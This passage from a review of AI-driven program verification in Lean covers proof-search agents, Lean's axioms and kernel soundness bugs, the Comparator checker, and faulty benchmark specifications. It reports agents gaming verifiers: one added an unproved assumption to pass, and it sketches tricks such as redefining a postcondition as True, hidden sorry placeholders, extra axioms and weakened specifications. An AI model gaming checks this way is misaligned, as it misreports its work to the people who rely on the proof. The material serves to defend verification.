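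| Lean4Commit0 | 13.9% | 17.6% | 13.9% | 22.2% |

Planning the proof as well added 3.3 to 8.3 points. The gain was nine tasks each on VERINA and Lean4Commit0, and two or three on AlgoVeri. The AlgoVeri figure of 44.8% must be slightly off, because it does not correspond to a whole number of the benchmark's 77 tasks. Li and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the AlgoVeri gain is too small to rely on. The consistent lead across four models and three benchmarks is more convincing. These VERINA scores are lower than Yao's partly because solutions also had to use a prescribed algorithm or meet a running-time limit.

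On difficult tasks, the most expensive quarter of each benchmark, P³ also cost 3% to 40% less than the cheaper of the other two agents and took 3% to 37% less time than the faster one. Planning sometimes made easier tasks more expensive.

One AlgoVeri task requires deleting an entry from a type of red-black tree. The program-first agent tried to delete the entry within the existing structure and wrote 6,344 lines without finishing the proof. P³ compared this plan with rebuilding the tree, chose to rebuild, and finished in 1,105 lines. The program-first agent also succeeded when it rebuilt the tree, in 1,176 lines, so almost all of the benefit on this task came from choosing the right program.

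The choice also has a drawback, since the program that is easiest to prove correct may be a poor one. A search that looks at every element of a sorted list is much easier to verify than binary search, but far slower on long lists. Li and colleagues therefore added the instructions about algorithms and running time. Lean's proof does not cover whether the program follows these instructions, so a language model judges that, as in AlgoVeri's original tests.

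P³ also provides evidence in the dispute over fixed strategies, because it makes a general agent work in a set order and beats the same agent without one. But Kan and colleagues get some support from the program-first strategy, which did worse than the plain agent in six of eight combinations on VERINA and AlgoVeri. A strategy can help or hurt even a strong model, depending on what it makes the model do.

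### A comparison that could settle the dispute

Neither Yao's experiment nor P³ isolates the question of how to search for a proof, because in both the model could change the program. A direct test would fix the program and the theorem, and give one model the same tools and the same amount of money in three arrangements:

- a single agent, restarted if it gives up early, until it has spent its budget
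- the same agent with the option of starting children, as in EasyProver
- a fixed loop like Goedel-Code-Prover's, with the same model proposing the lemmas and proving them

The budget would have to include failed attempts and the computers that run Lean, which are a substantial expense when hundreds of sub-agents work at once. Results at several budgets would be more useful than a single score. The ranking of Yao's two designs reversed at around 120,000 tokens, and a test at one budget would have missed this.

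The tasks must be hard enough for the designs' scores to differ. VERINA and AlgoVeri no longer are, at least for the best models, but EasyProver proved only 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 harder tasks based on Rust programs. A sample that large also makes small differences easier to detect. If two designs each succeed about half the time and their results are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 8 percentage points on 77 tasks, but only 1.6 points on 2,000. A five-point gain would be hard to distinguish from chance on the smaller set but fairly clear on the larger one.

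Running the test with a weaker model as well would show whether the answer depends on the model. If the single agent matched hierarchical search at every budget with a frontier model but fell behind with a small one, Kan and colleagues would be right about the models they used, and hierarchical search would still be worth building for models cheap enough to run at scale.

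## What is checked before a proof counts

A proof search can use a model that invents lemmas, misreads error messages and sometimes cheats, because Lean's small kernel decides whether the finished proof is valid. The guarantee then rests on four things:

- the kernel, which must reject every invalid proof
- the axioms, which are statements that a proof may use without proving them
- the definitions, such as `filterlist` and the program itself, which give the theorem its meaning
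- the theorem statement, which must express the intended requirement

Readers can't tell from the phrase "checked in Lean" how many of the necessary checks anyone has done. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, warns that AI-generated Lean code needs further tests before the phrase means much. It adds that nobody had yet run those tests systematically on OpenAI's papers.

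### Files that look finished

The *Validating a Lean Proof* section of the Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit the system. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. This precaution is sensible because one of Ma and colleagues' agents passed the verifier by adding an unproved assumption.

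The simplest trick is to prove a different theorem. An agent could add a convenient hypothesis to the statement or, less visibly, change a definition. If it redefined `postcond` as `True`, the text of `FindSingleNumber_spec` would stay the same, but a one-line proof would be enough. EasyProver prevents this by freezing the file up to and including the theorem statement, so its agents can change only the proof.

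A file may also contain a leftover placeholder. Suppose an agent proves `FindSingleNumber_spec` from its lemmas but leaves `sorry` in the proof of `single_unique`. Lean treats every `sorry` as an axiom called `sorryAx`, and the command `#print axioms FindSingleNumber_spec` shows it because the command lists every axiom that the theorem uses, directly or through its lemmas. Lean's editor still puts a blue double check mark next to the main theorem, because the mark means only that the kernel has accepted that theorem's own proof. Searching the file for `sorry` can also miss the placeholder, because the unfinished lemma may be in an imported file.

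The agent could also declare `single_unique` as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. A list of permitted axioms blocks this, because `#print axioms` would show a name that is not on the list. The rule applies even if the axiom is true, since the file doesn't prove it.

Lean files can also contain programs that run during compilation. Tactics are the usual example, but such a program could also add a theorem without sending it to the kernel, or tamper with other files on the computer. The manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks:

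| Problem | First check in the series that catches it |
|---|---|
| `sorry` in the theorem's own proof | the editor's check marks |
| `sorry` in a lemma that the theorem uses | `#print axioms` |
| an extra axiom | `#print axioms` |
| a theorem that bypassed the kernel | `lean4checker`, which sends the stored proofs through the kernel again |
| a changed definition or misleading notation | Comparator |
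| code that attacks the checker or the computer | Comparator |

### The three permitted axioms

Li and colleagues accept a proof from Goedel-Code-Prover only if it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones:

- `propext` states that two statements are equal if each implies the other. A proof can then replace "A and B" with "B and A" anywhere in a formula.
- `Classical.choice` provides an element of any type that has at least one, without a method for computing it. Lean's library uses it to derive the rule that every statement is either true or false.
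- `Quot.sound` concerns types that treat certain different objects as the same. For example, if lists that differ only in their order count as the same collection, this axiom makes [1, 2] and [2, 1] equal as collections.

Mathematicians use these principles routinely, but Lean cannot prove that its own logic is free of contradictions. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent together with the assumption that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large for ZFC to prove that they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves the stronger result that any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers is provable in Lean exactly when it is provable in that extended set theory. This covers theorems like `FindSingleNumber_spec`, because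 lists of integers can be encoded as whole numbers. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore mean a contradiction in the extended set theory too, and a bug in the software is a far more likely cause of a false theorem.

### Proofs that trust compiled code

Lean can prove some statements by calculation. For example, to prove that `FindSingleNumber` returns 1 for [2, 1, 3, 2, 3], Lean's kernel can evaluate the program step by step. This is slow for long calculations, so Lean can also use *native evaluation*, which compiles the program, runs it as machine code and accepts the result.

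The proof then depends on the compiler as well as the kernel, and on every library function for which an author has given the compiler a faster replacement. Suppose a function f is defined to return 0, but its replacement mistakenly returns 1. The kernel can prove that f equals 0, while native evaluation "proves" that f equals 1. Together these results imply 0 = 1, from which any theorem follows.

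Li and colleagues reject proofs that use `Lean.ofReduceBool` or `Lean.trustCompiler`, the axioms that marked native evaluation at the time, because such proofs bypass the kernel's step-by-step checking. Breitner (2026) explains in *Heads up* that the kernel used to call the compiled code itself. The tactic now runs the code and adds an axiom that states the result. Each calculation gets its own axiom, with `_native` in its name. A check that bans only the two old names would miss these axioms, but a check that permits only three named axioms rejects them.

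The strict rule excludes proofs by `bv_decide`, a tactic for the fixed-size integers common in real programs, although the manual considers such uses generally trustworthy. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of the Lean community's conversations, Mirek Olšák argued that native evaluation should eventually become trusted, though he acknowledged that it relies on much more code than the kernel. Mathlib does not allow native evaluation. The strict rule makes sense for a benchmark because independent checkers have no access to Lean's compiler and so cannot check calculations that depend on it.

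### The final check with Comparator

Comparator is a tool for judging proofs from people or models that the user does not trust. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, originally built it for a series of AI mathematics competitions and launched it in June 2026, according to Lean's timeline.

The user first writes a *challenge* file with the definitions and the theorem, leaving `sorry` as the proof. For FindSingleNumber, this file would contain `precond`, `postcond`, `filterlist`, the program and the unproved `FindSingleNumber_spec`. The prover submits a *solution* file with the same theorem and a proof. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation page, describes the steps that follow:

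1. Comparator compiles the challenge in a sandbox, which restricts where the code can write, and exports the result to a separate format.
2. It does the same with the solution.
3. It compares the two theorem statements and every definition they depend on. A solution that redefined `postcond` as `True` would fail here.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It sends the exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user chooses, through other kernels.

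Comparator avoids loading Lean's compiled files directly, because an attacker could craft one that corrupts the program reading it. The user also should not compile the solution before running the tool, because compilation runs the solution's code, which could alter the challenge file.

Ganguly and colleagues count an EasyProver proof only after Comparator accepts it. An agent's report of success is only text from a language model. A successful local test is stronger evidence, but it shows only that a tactic closed one goal in one agent's private copy of the project. Another goal may still be open, or the proof may depend on a lemma that the agent has not finished. When a proof looks complete, the system copies it into the shared solution file and checks the whole file again. If the check fails, the system undoes the change and continues the search.

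In another Zulip Chat Archive discussion, Jason Rute noted that such comparison tools sometimes reject a solution over a tiny difference in syntax, and Eric Wieser added that identical text can mean different things in different files.

Comparator gives a weaker guarantee when the solution also has to supply a definition, such as the program. It checks the definition's name and type but cannot tell whether the definition is what the user wanted. In an example from the documentation, the solver has to decide whether a conjecture is true or false by supplying a statement and proving it equivalent to the conjecture. The expected answer is `True` or `False`, but a solver could supply the conjecture itself, which is trivially equivalent. Someone therefore has to inspect the definitions that the solution supplies.

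### False proofs that the kernel accepted

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The file contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

The proof exploited a bug that Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, described in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean allows *nested* data types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To process such a type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the original type had a parameter that none of its data fields mentioned, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel never checked the argument in that position. An invalid argument there could lead to a proof of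 `False`, and so of any theorem. Lean normally catches the invalid argument before it reaches the kernel, so the attack had to send the definition to the kernel directly.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small example and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. Until users installed the fix, Comparator offered no protection if it used only the official kernel, according to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

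This was one of several kernel bugs that people found with AI that summer. The table draws on those notes and on the release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). Nanoda is an independently developed kernel written in Rust.

| Date of fix | Flaw in the official kernel | Found by | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | a missing check on the values of some definitions | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | not reported |
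| 28 July | the unchecked argument in nested types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | an older version did |
| 21 August | equality tests that depended on earlier tests | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | no |
| 21 August | errors in deciding whether a term is a logical statement | not reported | yes |

The flaw in the equality tests was subtle. The kernel's test sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal, so it might confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, but not that a equals c. To save time, the kernel stored its positive results in groups, so after the first two tests it treated a and c as equal as well. The result of a test therefore depended on which tests had been run before it, and an OpenAI agent exploited this to produce two different false proofs. The corrected kernel stores only the pairs it has actually compared.

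The bug fixed on 22 July was less serious for Comparator users because it could be exploited only if hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel, and Comparator runs the two in separate processes. The notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) make the same distinction for a further series of fixed bugs, some of which did affect Comparator.

Bugs outside the kernel can also produce misleading results. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's blue check marks next to a nonsensical proof. The cause was a flaw in a function that cuts strings into pieces, which the security company found while using GPT-5.6 for code review. The flaw affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it in the first test release of 4.34.

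Ganguly and colleagues ran EasyProver on Lean 4.32, which predates the August fixes. The bugs fixed then are very unlikely to have let a false proof through, since the known attacks need specially constructed input, but rechecking the proofs with a current set of kernels would remove the doubt.

### What a second checker adds

Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. That version checked the argument that the official kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug. The proof exploited this bug with an expression placed where the official kernel didn't check. Nanoda's developers had already fixed the bug, so the current version would have rejected the proof.

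Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. He considers stored proof terms a waste of memory. He prefers an older design in which the programming language itself ensures that only the kernel can create theorems, so the proofs don't need to be kept. He also objects to kernels that do too much. The Collatz bug supports that objection, because it arose in the handling of a complicated kind of data type.

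Three weeks later, nanoda rejected both false proofs that OpenAI's agent had built from the equality bug. This weakens Paulson's case against independent checkers, although people found the bug by looking for it, not through a routine second check. Both kernels accepted a false proof based on the other August bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the Collatz bug because its developer copied that part of the design from the official kernel. A second kernel makes a false proof harder to construct, but how much harder depends on how different the two kernels are.

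Lean's developers have since added kernels with correctness proofs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura presents con-leche, a kernel that Claude models wrote in Lean and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out a proof of `False` if that set theory is consistent. The kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

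Some trust is still needed. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, so a kernel bug could in principle have let a mistake through, though other kernels can check the same proof. Lean's compiler could also turn correct source code into a faulty program. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved in Lean that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler error would now have to affect both languages in the same way. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs a proof through the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean.

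The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, has 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. In late November 2026, the official kernel rejected all the invalid proofs and accepted all the valid ones. Con-leche, another kernel, made no errors but gave no verdict on three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones. The results show that the kernels handle the errors in the test set, but they could still miss a new kind of bug.

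In November, the Lean community used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner (2026) adds in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But leftover placeholders and added assumptions have already appeared in ordinary benchmark submissions, so for most users, checking the axiom list and comparing the statements matter more than running a fifth kernel.

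## When the specification is wrong or too weak

A proof that passes Comparator shows only that the code meets its specification, which may itself be wrong or too weak. A 2026 audit found faults in half of the reference specifications in CLEVER, one of the three benchmarks used to evaluate Goedel-Code-Prover.

### Too strong, too weak, or both

In the earlier example of finding the largest number in a list, the precondition is that the list is not empty, and the postcondition is that the result is in the list and no element is larger.

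Without the precondition, this specification is too strong because it requires the program to return an element of the list even when the list is empty. No program can do that, so the verification goal is false regardless of the code.

A specification that is too weak causes no such trouble. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a "maximum" function whose postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. In Lean it could look like this:

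```lean
def maxPost (nums : List Int) (result : Int) : Prop := result ≥ 0

def badMax (nums : List Int) : Int := 0

theorem badMax_spec (nums : List Int) : maxPost nums (badMax nums) := by
  simp [maxPost, badMax]
```

The program returns 0 instead of 7 on [5, 3, 7], but the theorem is true and has a one-line proof, which the kernel accepts.

This postcondition also excludes correct programs, because the largest number in [−5, −3] is −3. One specification can thus be too weak and too strong at once, and it helps to have separate names for the two faults. Ye and colleagues call a specification *sound* if it accepts only correct programs and *complete* if it accepts all of them. Let P₀ and Q₀ be the intended precondition and postcondition, and P and Q the ones under examination. The definitions then come down to four implications, with those for the postcondition restricted to valid inputs:

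| | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | P₀ → P (covers every input it should) | P → P₀ (covers no other inputs) |
| Postcondition | Q → Q₀ (accepts only right outputs) | Q₀ → Q (accepts every right output) |

The arrows for the precondition run the opposite way because the program must handle more inputs when the precondition is wider. The maximum specification without its precondition is sound but incomplete. The one that requires only a non-negative result is neither sound nor complete.

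### The audit of CLEVER

CLEVER's 161 reference specifications are handwritten. *Clever* reports that the designers meant them to be complete, and that each took 25 minutes on average to write, plus 15 minutes for a colleague to review.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* describes the audit, in which three agent systems worked through every entry: Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and Kimi K2.5 in OpenHands. Each agent wrote a specification from the English description and tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. It also wrote programs and tried to prove them correct. If an agent thought equivalence could not be proved, it could report either an error in one of the specifications or two defensible readings of the description. It had to support the report with an argument or a counterexample.

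The researchers merged the reports from Claude's runs into one verdict per entry and inspected the arguments. They found 80 entries with a faulty reference specification, 4 that are infeasible because of parts a solver cannot change, and 13 with ambiguous descriptions. Two entries fall into two of these categories, so the findings affect 95 of the 161 entries. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. The researchers did not use the other two agents' reports to reach the verdicts, but at least one of those agents blamed the reference in 77 of the 81 entries where the reference or a function it relies on was faulty.

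Entry 72 is a particularly awkward case. The program receives a list q and a number w, and must return true exactly when q reads the same in both directions and its sum is at most w. *Clever* prints this postcondition as an example of good practice:

```lean
(result → List.Palindrome q) ∧
(result → List.sum q ≤ w) ∧
(¬ List.Palindrome q → ¬ result) ∧
(¬ (List.sum q ≤ w) → ¬ result)
```

The last two lines are logically equivalent to the first two, and no line requires the result to be true. A program that always returns false therefore satisfies the specification, even for q = [3, 2, 3] and w = 9, where the answer should be true. The designers had chosen this form over a shorter, correct one, `result ↔ (List.Palindrome q) ∧ (List.sum q ≤ w)`, because a model could copy the shorter formula straight into its program.

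Most of the faults, in 48 of the 80 entries, come from pitfalls of writing logic in Lean. In 15 entries, the authors confused "and" with "if … then". For example, entry 49 concerns remainders modulo p, and its reference requires p > 0 instead of assuming it, so no output is acceptable when p is 0. Another 12 entries lack necessary parentheses. Lean parses `A → B ↔ C` as `(A → B) ↔ C`. An author who means "if A, then B exactly when C" intends no requirement when A is false, but the parsed formula requires C to be true in that case.

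The reference specification describes the wrong task in 21 entries. One, for an encryption function, shifts the letters in the wrong direction and so describes decryption. Another selects the smallest prime in a list, but the described task is to select the largest.

Two of the infeasible entries depend on open problems in mathematics. A correctness proof for one would essentially have to prove the Collatz conjecture, and the other needs infinitely many primes among the Fibonacci numbers. A third comes with a helper function that fails on division by zero. The fourth asks for a root of a polynomial but requires a rational number, and x³ + 2 has no rational root. (Its reference accepts an approximate root, which the description never mentions, so the auditors list this entry as ambiguous too.)

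### When an equivalence proof misleads

CLEVER scores a model's specification S by comparing it with the hidden reference R. The model has to prove

∀f, (∀x, S(f, x)) ↔ (∀x, R(f, x)),

where f is a program and x an input. In words, every program that meets one specification on all inputs also meets the other. This is a much stricter test than trying a few examples, but it presumes that R is the only right reading of the description.

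Suppose the task is to return the positive numbers in a list. For [3, −1, 2], one specification may accept only [3, 2], which keeps the original order, while another also accepts [2, 3]. A program that sorts its answer meets only the second specification, so the two are not equivalent. The task description supports either reading. In entry 30, the agents fail because the reference specification allows any order, but their specifications require the original one.

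When the researchers added example inputs, test cases and style advice, the number of Claude's specifications that counted as valid readings rose from 147 to 157, but the number it proved equivalent to the reference fell from 59 to 56. They then asked Claude to write every admissible reading for the 105 entries without a match, and 15 of its 290 specifications matched. The agents themselves judged whether a specification was valid, though the researchers checked Claude's arguments.

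The theorem can also be true simply because no program can meet either specification. Suppose S requires the largest number in a list, R requires the smallest, and both lack the precondition that the list is not empty. No output satisfies S or R for the empty list, so "f meets S on all inputs" and "f meets R on all inputs" are both false for every f. That makes them equivalent, and Lean accepts the proof. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind, on entries 67 and 160.

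Comparing the specifications one input at a time would expose the difference, because a program that returns 7 on [5, 3, 7] satisfies S on that input but violates R. The auditors suggest either this comparison or a program with a correctness proof for each specification, which would show that both can be satisfied.

### What the faults do to proof rates

The audit also measured how often each agent could write a program and prove it correct against the reference. The middle column covers the 78 entries with a sound reference and no infeasible parts, and the last column covers the 81 faulty ones.

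| Agent | All 161 entries | 78 sound entries | 81 faulty entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 104 (65%) | 70 (90%) | 34 (42%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 105 (65%) | 72 (92%) | 33 (41%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77 (48%) | 53 (68%) | 24 (30%) |

The faults distort the score in both directions. They make some tasks impossible, so the score understates how well the agents do on sound ones. They also let agents earn credit for proofs that mean little, and about a third of Claude's proofs concern a faulty entry. Claude produced proofs more often when the fault weakened the specification. By the auditors' rough classification, there were 17 such faults, and Claude produced a proof for 13 of them, compared with 21 of the other 64.

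Goedel-Code-Prover's rate of 54.0% on CLEVER has the same defect. Li and colleagues refuted only 10 of CLEVER's goals, compared with the 80 faulty references. One likely reason is that GPT-5.2 wrote the programs for the benchmark's specifications, and a model given a faulty specification can write a program that fits it. The rate still measures theorem proving fairly, since a true statement about a badly specified program still needs a proof, but it doesn't measure the share of programs that do what their descriptions ask.

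The original tests produced at most one success on CLEVER's full task, while the best result in the audit was 59 successes. Newer models, better tools and more time explain the rise. Many of the remaining failures are due to the benchmark itself.

### Accepted, linked and faithful

In CLEVER every proof at least concerns a specification that somebody wrote with care. When a model writes the specification too, even that may be missing. Vempaty and colleagues separate three properties that a single "verified" rate runs together:

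- *acceptance*: the verifier accepts the program
- *link*: at least one postcondition refers to a separately defined specification
- *fidelity*: the specification captures the informal requirement

They first examined an existing pipeline in which a model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of Python tasks, with ten samples per task.

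| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted samples with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted samples linked to a defined specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Nearly 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs have no postcondition, so Dafny proves that they are well formed and terminate but proves nothing about whether their answers are right. The prompt is a plausible cause, because the model imitates its example program, which has no postcondition and states the expected outputs in a form that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Most of the programs were still good, and 92.6% of all the HumanEval samples passed the basic tests. Confidence in the programs' answers rests on those tests, since the proofs provide little evidence that the answers are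 correct.

Vempaty and colleagues stress that a missing link does not prove that a specification is empty. A postcondition written directly into the program, such as "the result equals 2x", can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition. A program can also refer to a named condition that is always true. The 1.9% is therefore not the share of meaningful proofs. But this caveat applies only to programs with a postcondition, so that share can hardly exceed 5.3% on HumanEval.

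The same researchers' system, VCG, rejects any component without a link. On two sets of Rust tasks, they ran hidden tests on samples in which every component had passed both this check and Dafny's verification. On MBPP-Rust, 124 of 1,080 failed (11.5%), and on the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8%). A failure could come from a specification that misses the requirement, or from an error in the translation to Rust, the test set-up or the tests themselves. The figures do not show how common each cause was.

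*Post2Exe*, a method from the VeriContest benchmark, checks specifications directly. It turns a postcondition into a small program and tests whether the program accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Of the 1,316 VeriContest samples that had passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed a set of checks that included Post2Exe and a comparison of the preconditions. So a correct program can have a valid proof against a specification that is probably inadequate.

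### What refutations reveal

A specification that is too strong can at least be detected, because a good prover may refute the goal. Goedel-Code-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle each refuted 23 of VERINA's goals, quite possibly the same ones, and Goedel-Code-Prover refuted another 10 on CLEVER and 14 on AlgoVeri. The provers found contradictions in VERINA even though at least two of its designers had reviewed each task and every reference specification had passed its tests.

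A counterexample shows that the program and the specification disagree but not which of them is wrong. Before the main audit, the CLEVER auditors ran several provers on a smaller part of that benchmark and on VERINA. The provers exposed 23 faulty entries, 17 in CLEVER and 6 in VERINA, and Claude Code then proposed repairs. Nine corrected the logic of the specification, five added a missing precondition, three fixed a boundary error and six fixed the program. An agent built on Claude Code proved 20 of the 23 repaired goals. (The six faults in VERINA are far fewer than Aristotle's 23, perhaps because the experiment used a different release.)

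Ganguly and colleagues use refutation to check specifications as they build a benchmark. Their pipeline, AEGIS, translates Rust programs into Lean, and one agent writes specifications for them. Some are meant to hold and others to fail, for instance because a precondition is missing or a bound is off by one. A second agent, EasyProver, then tries to prove or refute each specification. If it refutes one meant to hold or proves one meant to fail, the first agent misjudged the program. If it can do neither, the check gives no information.

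Refutation cannot detect a goal that is too weak, however, because such a goal is true and has no counterexample. In the CLEVER audit, Claude's attempts to prove programs correct exposed 44 of the 81 faulty entries, while comparing two specifications with each other exposed nearly all of them. AEGIS filters out trivial statements, but a non-trivial, true specification can still omit most of what the user cares about.

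### Testing the specification itself

A proof cannot show that a specification is too weak, so researchers test specifications much as programmers test code. Ye and colleagues check a generated specification against right and wrong outputs and against valid and invalid inputs. VERINA has a median of 5 positive and 12 negative tests per task, and the negative tests are altered versions of correct examples.

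The earlier task of removing the element at position k from an array has the precondition k < size. If a model writes k < size − 1, the precondition wrongly rejects the valid test with five elements and k = 4. If it writes k < size + 1, the precondition wrongly accepts the invalid test with k = 5. Lean can evaluate many such cases directly. For statements with additional variables, it tries random values, and for a few complicated ones it returns "unknown".

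Such tests can miss many faults. The CLEVER auditors cite an earlier study in which random testing of the specifications flagged 18 of the 161 entries, while their audit found 80 faulty references.

Another way to test a specification is to make a small edit that breaks a correct program. If the altered program still satisfies the specification, the specification is too weak. For example, changing the maximum program to return the smallest element would expose the postcondition "the result is at least 0" as too weak, since the altered program returns 3 on [5, 3, 7] and still satisfies it. But the same edit would not expose a postcondition that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element. To expose that one, the edit would have to make the program return a number larger than every element, such as 8. The method therefore depends on choosing edits that violate the missing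 requirement, and some edits do not change the program's behaviour at all. Ganguly and colleagues used altered programs to generate extra tasks for AEGIS but did not evaluate them.

### How much each check misses

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies several checks to the same specifications, so the checks can be compared. Four systems with five language models wrote specifications and proofs for 762 Rust tasks, each with a reference specification. The study rates the results on six dimensions: similarity of wording to the reference, a language model's judgement of the intent, acceptance by Verus, triviality, logical comparison with the reference, and behaviour on tests. It treats the first two only as hints because neither can establish a logical relation.

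To check for triviality, Verus tries to prove that the precondition is always false or the postcondition is always true. To compare the specification with the reference, it tries to prove the four implications P₀ → P, Q → Q₀, P → P₀ and Q₀ → Q, where P₀ and Q₀ now stand for the reference precondition and postcondition. For example, one generated specification for a program that returns a shortest list from a collection required the result to have the minimum length but didn't require it to come from the collection. For the collection {[1, 2], [3]}, it would accept [9]. Verus accepted the program, but the implication Q → Q₀ fails.

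Wang and colleagues examined 7,081 accepted results, of which only 42.3% passed the checks for triviality, behaviour and agreement with the reference. The tests alone rejected 23.6%. Of the results that passed every available test, Verus could prove 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

Verus may fail to prove an implication because the implication is false or because the solver could not find a proof, so these figures do not mean that more than half of the specifications were wrong. Of the flagged results, 55% were flagged only because a proof failed. The other 45% had firmer evidence against them, usually a concrete input or output that the specification handled wrongly.

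Wang and colleagues wanted to find out what tests overlook, so they took specifications equivalent to their references and made one half of each slightly stronger or weaker. They kept 943 altered versions in which Verus confirmed the change and still accepted the program, then ran the tests on them.

| Change to the specification | Versions | Detected by the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger precondition | 394 | 391 |
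| Weaker precondition | 62 | 46 |
| Weaker postcondition | 415 | 334 |
| Stronger postcondition | 72 | 0 |

A negative test reveals that a condition has been weakened only if no other condition rejects the test. In one task, the researchers removed the requirement N > 0, but every invalid test with N = 0 also had an array of the wrong length, so the specification still rejected them all. Each negative test should therefore break only one requirement.

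The zero in the last row has a different cause. The tests take their correct outputs from the reference program, and the program in each altered version provably satisfies the stronger postcondition. If the two programs behave alike, no correct output can violate that postcondition. For example, a specification for returning the positive numbers in a list may wrongly require the original order, but outputs from a program that happens to keep the order will never expose the error. Detecting it requires a second correct program that behaves differently, or a comparison with another specification.

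Comparing a specification with a reference can mislead if the reference is wrong. Wang and colleagues selected 61 suspicious-looking references from a set of 762, and reviewers judged 36 of them to be probably defective. Because the 61 were the most likely to be defective, this proportion does not estimate the rate for the whole set. The reference for finding the smallest number in an array did not require the result to be in the array, but all 11 accepted specifications for that task, from five different models, did. After the researchers added the missing condition, 10 of the 11 were equivalent to the reference. Agreement between models was a good clue here, but models may also misinterpret a task in the same way, so a person still has to decide what the task requires.

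### Where people come in

CLEVER's record suggests that a second reader is not enough to catch errors in a specification. Reviewers can easily miss a pair of parentheses, or fail to notice that four conditions amount to two. Agents were good at finding such errors, and the experts could confirm them once they had a concrete counterexample.

Large verification projects can divide the work in the same way. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), which covers a data-compression library written in C, the proving agents may not change any definition or specification. When an agent finds that a goal cannot be proved, it must diagnose the cause and propose one specific fix, which a person reviews before anything changes. This stops an agent from weakening a specification to make its proof succeed. But the review starts only after a proof fails,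 so the agent has no reason to report a specification that was too weak from the outset.

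## From Lean functions to real programs

Most of the programs these provers have verified are far simpler than ordinary software. A Lean function such as FindSingleNumber works with whole numbers of any size, never changes a value it has already computed, and always returns a result. An ordinary program stores numbers in a fixed number of bits, changes data in place, can crash or run forever, and consists of many functions that call one another.

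A correct formula can fail in a real program simply because machine integers have a limited size. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes such a bug in varinteger, a small Rust library. One of its functions decodes signed numbers from unsigned ones, so that 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for 0, −1, 1, −2 and 2. An odd number v stands for −(v + 1)/2. The largest unsigned 64-bit number, 2^64 − 1, is odd and stands for −2^63, which a signed 64-bit number can hold. But the function first calculates v + 1, which is one too large for 64 bits. A debug build crashes at this point, while a release build wraps the sum round to 0 and continues with the wrong number. With Lean's unlimited integers the formula is right for every v, so a proof about that version would not reveal the bug.

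### Translating Rust into Lean

To prove something about the Rust program itself, researchers first translate it into Lean. A tool called Charon reduces the program to a simpler form, based on the Rust compiler's intermediate code. A second tool, Aeneas, turns the result into pure Lean functions.

Aeneas can do this because Rust's compiler ensures that while one part of a program can modify a piece of data, no other part can use it. Aeneas can therefore replace an in-place change with a function that returns a new version of the data, without affecting how the rest of the program behaves.

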